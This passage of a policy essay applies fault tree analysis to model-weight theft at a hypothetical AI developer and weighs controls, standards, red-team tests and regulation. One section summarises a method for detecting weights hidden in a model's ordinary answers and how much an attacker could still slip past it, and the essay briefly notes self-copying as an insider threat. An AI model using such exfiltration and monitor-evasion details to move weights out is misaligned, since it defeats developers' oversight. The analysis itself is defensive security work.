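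The plan {b, c, e} costs more than {d, e} and protects less, because three controls have to hold instead of two. This comparison assumes the controls are equally reliable, but some of RAND's experts thought output limits were ineffective. If Fernhill's output limit failed more than 19% of the time and the other controls still failed 10% of the time each, {b, c, e} would protect better.

Under these assumptions, adding a single control to {d, e} leaves the chance of theft at 19%. If Fernhill also protects the administrator's account, for example, an attacker can still use hostile code to read the weights and breach the key-storage device to get the backup key. The chance falls only when Fernhill adds at least two controls in the right combination, such as a and k. A manager who bought one control a year, starting with whatever seemed most urgent, could easily spend 4 or 5 and not reduce the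 risk for some time.

Fernhill could also buy a second control for each of d and e. If that doubled the cost to 10 and a tenth of each pair's failures had a shared cause, the chance of theft would be about 4%, almost the same as with the five-event plan, which costs 17. If half of the failures had a shared cause, the chance would be about 10%. The main advantage of spreading controls over different events is that they are less likely to fail together, so the choice depends heavily on how different the second control is from the first.

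These percentages are illustrative, and assuming that every unprotected event occurs is very cautious. The ordering of the plans is more useful than the percentages. The analysts can repeat the calculation with other failure rates to see whether the ordering changes.

### Rules, tests and lead times

Fernhill's managers could use the cut sets to set a rule, for example that any theft must require at least three events. Three of the four current cut sets break this rule. Fernhill could fix this by giving a separate team a second key to the backups and setting up a team that can cut the outside connection. If r means that someone gets the second key and q means that nobody cuts the connection in time, the cut sets become {a, b, d, q}, {c, d, q}, {a, e, r} and {e, k, r}, which all comply. RAND's 2024 benchmarks, which include two independent layers of security at SL3 and four at SL4, serve a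 similar purpose.

An analyst can easily satisfy such a rule on paper by splitting one event in a cut set to make the set longer. The rule therefore has to define what counts as a separate event, perhaps by requiring that each has its own control and shares no known cause with the others. It also has to count undeveloped events. Fernhill has three of these directly under the top gate, so it would break the rule until someone analysed them.

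A red team can also use the chosen prevention set to decide where to start. To test {d, e}, Fernhill can give the testers everything else, including an administrator's account, a cooperative approver, running code and the backup key, and ask them to get a harmless file past the outbound limit or carry a dummy backup drive out. Testers who had to start outside the company might spend their few weeks trying to get past the login page and never reach the two controls the plan depends on.

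Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, proposes a more demanding version in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would lead quarterly exercises using unpublished software flaws and physical intrusion, and some tests would begin with an insider's credentials. Commercial testers cannot copy a state agency's methods, so these exercises would give better evidence about OC4 and OC5 than anything Fernhill could buy.

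Lead times can matter more than cost, because a prevention set is ready only when its slowest control is ready. If new hardware for the outbound limit takes 24 months to arrive and guards for the backup store take three, Fernhill has to order the hardware now but can wait 21 months to start on the guards. Putting off the hardware order until the guards are in place would delay the whole plan.

The draft SL5 Standard applies this reasoning to the industry. Thiergart and colleagues began with buildings, hardware and staff vetting because companies can't add these quickly once they need them. Their task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives this period as three to six months. Nevo also argues for preparing early, and suggests small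 pilot sites that could also hold a model in an emergency if developers found after training that it needed protection. A full-scale secure data centre would cost tens of billions of dollars.

Finally, the plan should name the attackers it is not designed to withstand. Fernhill's plan might state that it is not designed for OC5, does not cover an order from its own government, and rests on no analysis of the partner's site. Anthropic's August admission about state-backed hackers and sophisticated insiders is a real example. Customers and officials can learn more from it than from a list of the controls in place, because a long list can look reassuring whoever the attacker is.

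### Controls matched to single methods

Published security plans usually pair controls with individual attack methods. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) proposes 262 controls to protect weights from organised cybercrime and insiders. RAND adapted them from NIST's security catalogue and expects that a company could phase them in over six to 12 months. According to RAND's summary, the controls address 31 "high-feasibility" attack vectors. The summary does not mention combinations of vectors.

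Another RAND table pairs controls for model weights with the threats they mitigate. It lists model theft, model stealing, supply chain attacks and model extraction as the threats mitigated by encrypting the weights and restricting access to authorised staff. FedRAMP, the US government programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has used scores for a similar purpose. Its *Threat Based Risk Profiling Methodology* rates each control in NIST's catalogue by how well it helps to protect against, detect and respond to current threats.

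Pairing shows whether any known method lacks a defence, and a company can use it without diagramming its own systems. But the number of methods covered can be a misleading measure of protection. If Fernhill prevented a, b, e and k, it would cover four of its six events at a cost of 11, but a thief could still steal the weights using hostile code and a failed outbound limit. Preventing only d and e would block all four thefts at a cost of 5, while covering only two of the six events.

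Even a plan with a good control for every vector has this problem, because controls are imperfect. A company therefore needs to know which combinations of failures would allow a theft. With 262 controls to introduce over several months, it also needs to know which thefts remain possible at each stage.

The SL5 Standard goes a little further by considering how some steps combine in an attack. The current version has 43 controls in ten families, according to Thiergart and colleagues, and most of its guidance explains one control at a time. But it also describes "composition attacks", in which an attacker leaks data by combining operations that are each permitted. According to the draft, current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. Possible remedies are to have the chip check the whole sequence of tasks, or to allow only operations that have been verified to be safe both alone and together.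 This analysis covers only steps inside the hardware and does not extend to a complete theft.

### A physical limit on what leaves

The standard's best example of a control that works on many paths is its physical limit on outbound data. The standard places every system that reads the weights directly inside a "weight enclave", an isolated section within a network that has no outside connection. Hardware at the enclave's boundary caps how much data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues intend the cap to prevent a theft even if nobody notices the attempt.

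In Fernhill's tree, this control would prevent event d whether the attacker got the readable weights through a corrupt approver, hostile code or a compromised identity system, because all three routes have to pass the same boundary. A method missing from the tree would also have to pass it if it used the network.

The cap has to be based on the size of the smallest usable copy of the weights. Fernhill assumes 125 gigabytes, so a cap that keeps a copy from leaving within a year would let out only about 340 megabytes a day. The standard assumes that models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and says a company needs other controls if they aren't. It suggests making more room for necessary traffic by doing data-heavy work inside the enclave and removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they cross the boundary.

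A cap can also add a new branch to the tree. Under the standard, transfers too large for the network must travel on encrypted physical media. A thief could steal a shipment and its key, so Fernhill would have to add a cut set that resembles {e, k}. The standard calls for physical safeguards on these shipments and two-person approval for operations on the weights. A company that adopted the cap without adding the shipments to its tree would overestimate its protection.

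RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a stricter design for facilities that only run finished models. These SL5 facilities would have one-way data links and components whose most important functions have been mathematically verified. RAND says developers could build them today with proven technologies, which is more optimistic than its 2024 view of SL5 in general. But limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access would make them unsuitable for most work, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials.

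### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A strict cap on outgoing data is hard to combine with a public service, which may send out hundreds of gigabytes of answers a day. An attacker who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in those answers by making small changes to the wording. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to limit how much an attacker could hide.

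A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible token, and the software picks one using random-looking numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A separate, trusted server can repeat the calculation with the same model, prompt and seed. It should nearly always pick the same tokens, though small differences in how computers round numbers can occasionally change a pick. An attacker who wants to hide a message in the output has to change some of the picks, and the trusted server flags tokens that rounding differences are unlikely to explain.

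The checking server can process a finished answer all at once instead of token by token, which is typically three to ten times as fast. An attacker can still hide a little information in choices that look like rounding differences. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the method kept this hidden information below 0.5% of the traffic, slowing a theft by a factor of at least 200. If a service sends out about a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The rate of false alarms is less clear. It is below 1% in the paper's abstract but 0.01% in the introduction, and the difference would affect how many false alarms someone had to investigate.

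These figures are for a full-size copy. If Fernhill's service also sent out a terabyte a day, a thief could hide a 125-gigabyte compressed copy in three hours of unchecked traffic or about 25 days of checked traffic. Checking would slow the theft greatly, but if Fernhill's other monitoring had a 5% chance of noticing it each day, the thief would still finish unnoticed about 28% of the time.

Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker already controls the server and ask how fast the weights can leave it. In the tree, this means taking event c as given and strengthening the control on event d, so their method addresses one cut set, {c, d}. They acknowledge that other defences have to deal with stolen backups and side channels. The method also doesn't cover a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour. The checking server has to be separate in practice, because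 if the attacker could reach it through Fernhill's identity system, the same event could give them control of the service and disable the alarm.

### What companies promise and what the law asks

In their policies, developers mostly state which attackers they aim to withstand, or which measures they will take once a model becomes dangerous enough. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) made what the company calls "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a certain level of capability, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards, including some against the theft of weights. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic reported applying its third level of protection as a precaution, although its previous model had not required it.

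Version 3 of the policy changed this approach. The AI governance research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had earlier promised to pause if it could not put the required measures in place in time. The company now argues that some commitments make sense only if its competitors match them, and GovAI gives a RAND security level as an example. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy names SL4 and recommends that companies guard against insiders, including the chief executive. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, which has separate parts for industry-wide recommendations, the company's roadmap and its risk reports.

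A fault tree could add to a target like the recommendation about chief executives by showing when one person could cause every event in a cut set. At Fernhill, the chief executive might be able to obtain an administrator's account, press the second approver to agree and order an exception to the outbound limit, which would bring about all three events in {a, b, d}. A team whose policy names the attacker but doesn't cover combinations of events could easily count those three controls as separate protection.

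Other companies had promised less when Nevo reviewed their policies in 2025. Google DeepMind planned SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo blamed two market failures. A company suffers only part of the harm from a theft, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't.

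California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and Anthropic says its framework covers how it protects weights. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks its signatories for a framework. According to METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the code requires a "high-level description" of how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks now and how it plans to do so. The code has a benchmark for outside attackers and counts self-copying as an insider threat, so signatories have to think about who might take the weights. But a company could give a high-level description of its processes without working out which combinations of failures would lead to a theft.

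Members of Congress have called for AI security in general terms. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that ten representatives from both parties wrote to House leaders before the 2026 midterm elections, asking them to take up legislation on AI "oversight, security, and transparency". The representatives pointed to dozens of bipartisan bills and objected to relying on companies to report incidents voluntarily.

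Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked more specific questions that autumn. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, by the Reuters journalist Alper, reports that he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their weights, and for details of their defences. The answers could be valuable, since few such attempts are public, but they would leave out routes that nobody has tried or noticed. Khanna could learn more by also asking which single failures would be enough for a theft and which parts of the company nobody has analysed. A company could answer the second question, at least in outline, without helping a thief much.

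As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have published a fault tree for weight theft. Developers may have such trees internally, and they have good reasons to keep the details secret. A regulator could require the analysis without requiring publication.

How a regulator words its requirement would affect whether anyone looks at combinations. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) studies seven US security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemicals and health care, and distinguishes prescriptive, outcome-based and risk-informed requirements. The table shows how each might apply to Fernhill.

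| Kind of requirement | Possible wording | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | "Install a hardware limit on outbound data." | Fernhill could comply and still lose a backup drive |
| Outcome-based | "No OC3 attacker may obtain a usable copy." | Inspectors can't observe a theft that hasn't happened |
| Risk-informed | "List the combinations that lead to a theft and justify your controls." | The result is only as complete as the list |

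For a mandatory regime, Mitch and colleagues suggest combining all three, with developers submitting security plans and government testers trying to break in. This seems sensible for weight theft. A prescriptive minimum would address well-known weaknesses, the analysis would identify the remaining ones, and the tests could catch some of the mistakes in the analysis. The drawback is that Mitch and colleagues expect this approach to burden industry the most of the four they compare. Voluntary cooperation, the least burdensome, would probably leave standards uneven.

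### Whether the analysis is worth its cost

One objection is that companies already know what to do and haven't done it, so a better fault tree would not obviously help. In 2024 RAND listed several urgent measures, including keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, allowing fewer people access, hardening the interfaces to the weights and starting insider-threat programmes. None was in wide use, and RAND thought companies could manage all of them within a year. More than two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly still at or just below SL3.

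General security research also supports doing the basics first. According to Security Magazine, the non-profit Center for Internet Security calculated that its standard controls counter about 83% of the techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. If an ordinary checklist achieves that much, analysts' time might be better spent implementing it than working on cut sets.

Security work already burdens developers. According to Free Press Journal, Rosen, the former White House official, told the Financial Times that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can see, all of which could slow development. Anthropic has delayed its next training run and put strict limits on the use of its development computers, ynet reports. Mitch and colleagues warn that excessive requirements could also keep small firms out of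 the market. An analysis that takes skilled staff away from this work must be useful enough to justify their time.

The third objection is that the analysis can give false assurance. A manager who reads that {d, e} blocks every theft for 5 may stop looking for other routes, and the forgotten copy on the test machine would make that conclusion wrong. A formula can make a guess look like a proof, especially to people who didn't see the analysts argue about what to include.

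The objection about basics is right for a company that doesn't know where its weights are or still lets staff log in with only a password, and such a company should fix those problems without waiting for a tree. But fixing the basics overlaps with building a tree. A company has to list all its copies of the weights before it can move them onto a few monitored systems, and that list is also the first step in building the tree. A company introducing 262 controls also has to start somewhere, and a small tree lets it choose an order with little effort. The 83% figure has the same weakness as any count of methods, because a thief needs only one complete combination of methods, drawn from the remaining 17% and any that the controls fail to stop.

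The cost of the analysis should be weighed against what it might save. In Fernhill's case, the analysis distinguishes a plan costing 5 from others that cost up to 12 and would protect less. Real savings would be smaller if the cheaper plan were obvious without the analysis. The case for the analysis is stronger when decisions take years to reverse, such as where to build a data centre or which features to request from a chip maker. A company can replace the wrong login software in months, but if it discovers in 2029 that its buildings share a weakness, it may have to accept the weakness.

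The reply on false assurance is only partly convincing. Checklists can also mislead, since a company that has completed all 262 controls may feel safer than it is. RAND said in 2024 that its benchmarks were guidelines and not meant for a compliance regime. Unlike a checklist, a tree keeps undeveloped events visible in the results. But it doesn't help with omissions that nobody has noticed, and a precise list of cut sets may make people less likely to suspect them.

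Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Developers could test whether that should include fault tree analysis. Two teams with equal budgets could each plan the defences of a similar system, one from a catalogue of controls and the other from a fault tree, and the same red team could then attack both. One trial would not settle the question, because the result would depend on the teams and the system, but it would be better evidence than either side has now.
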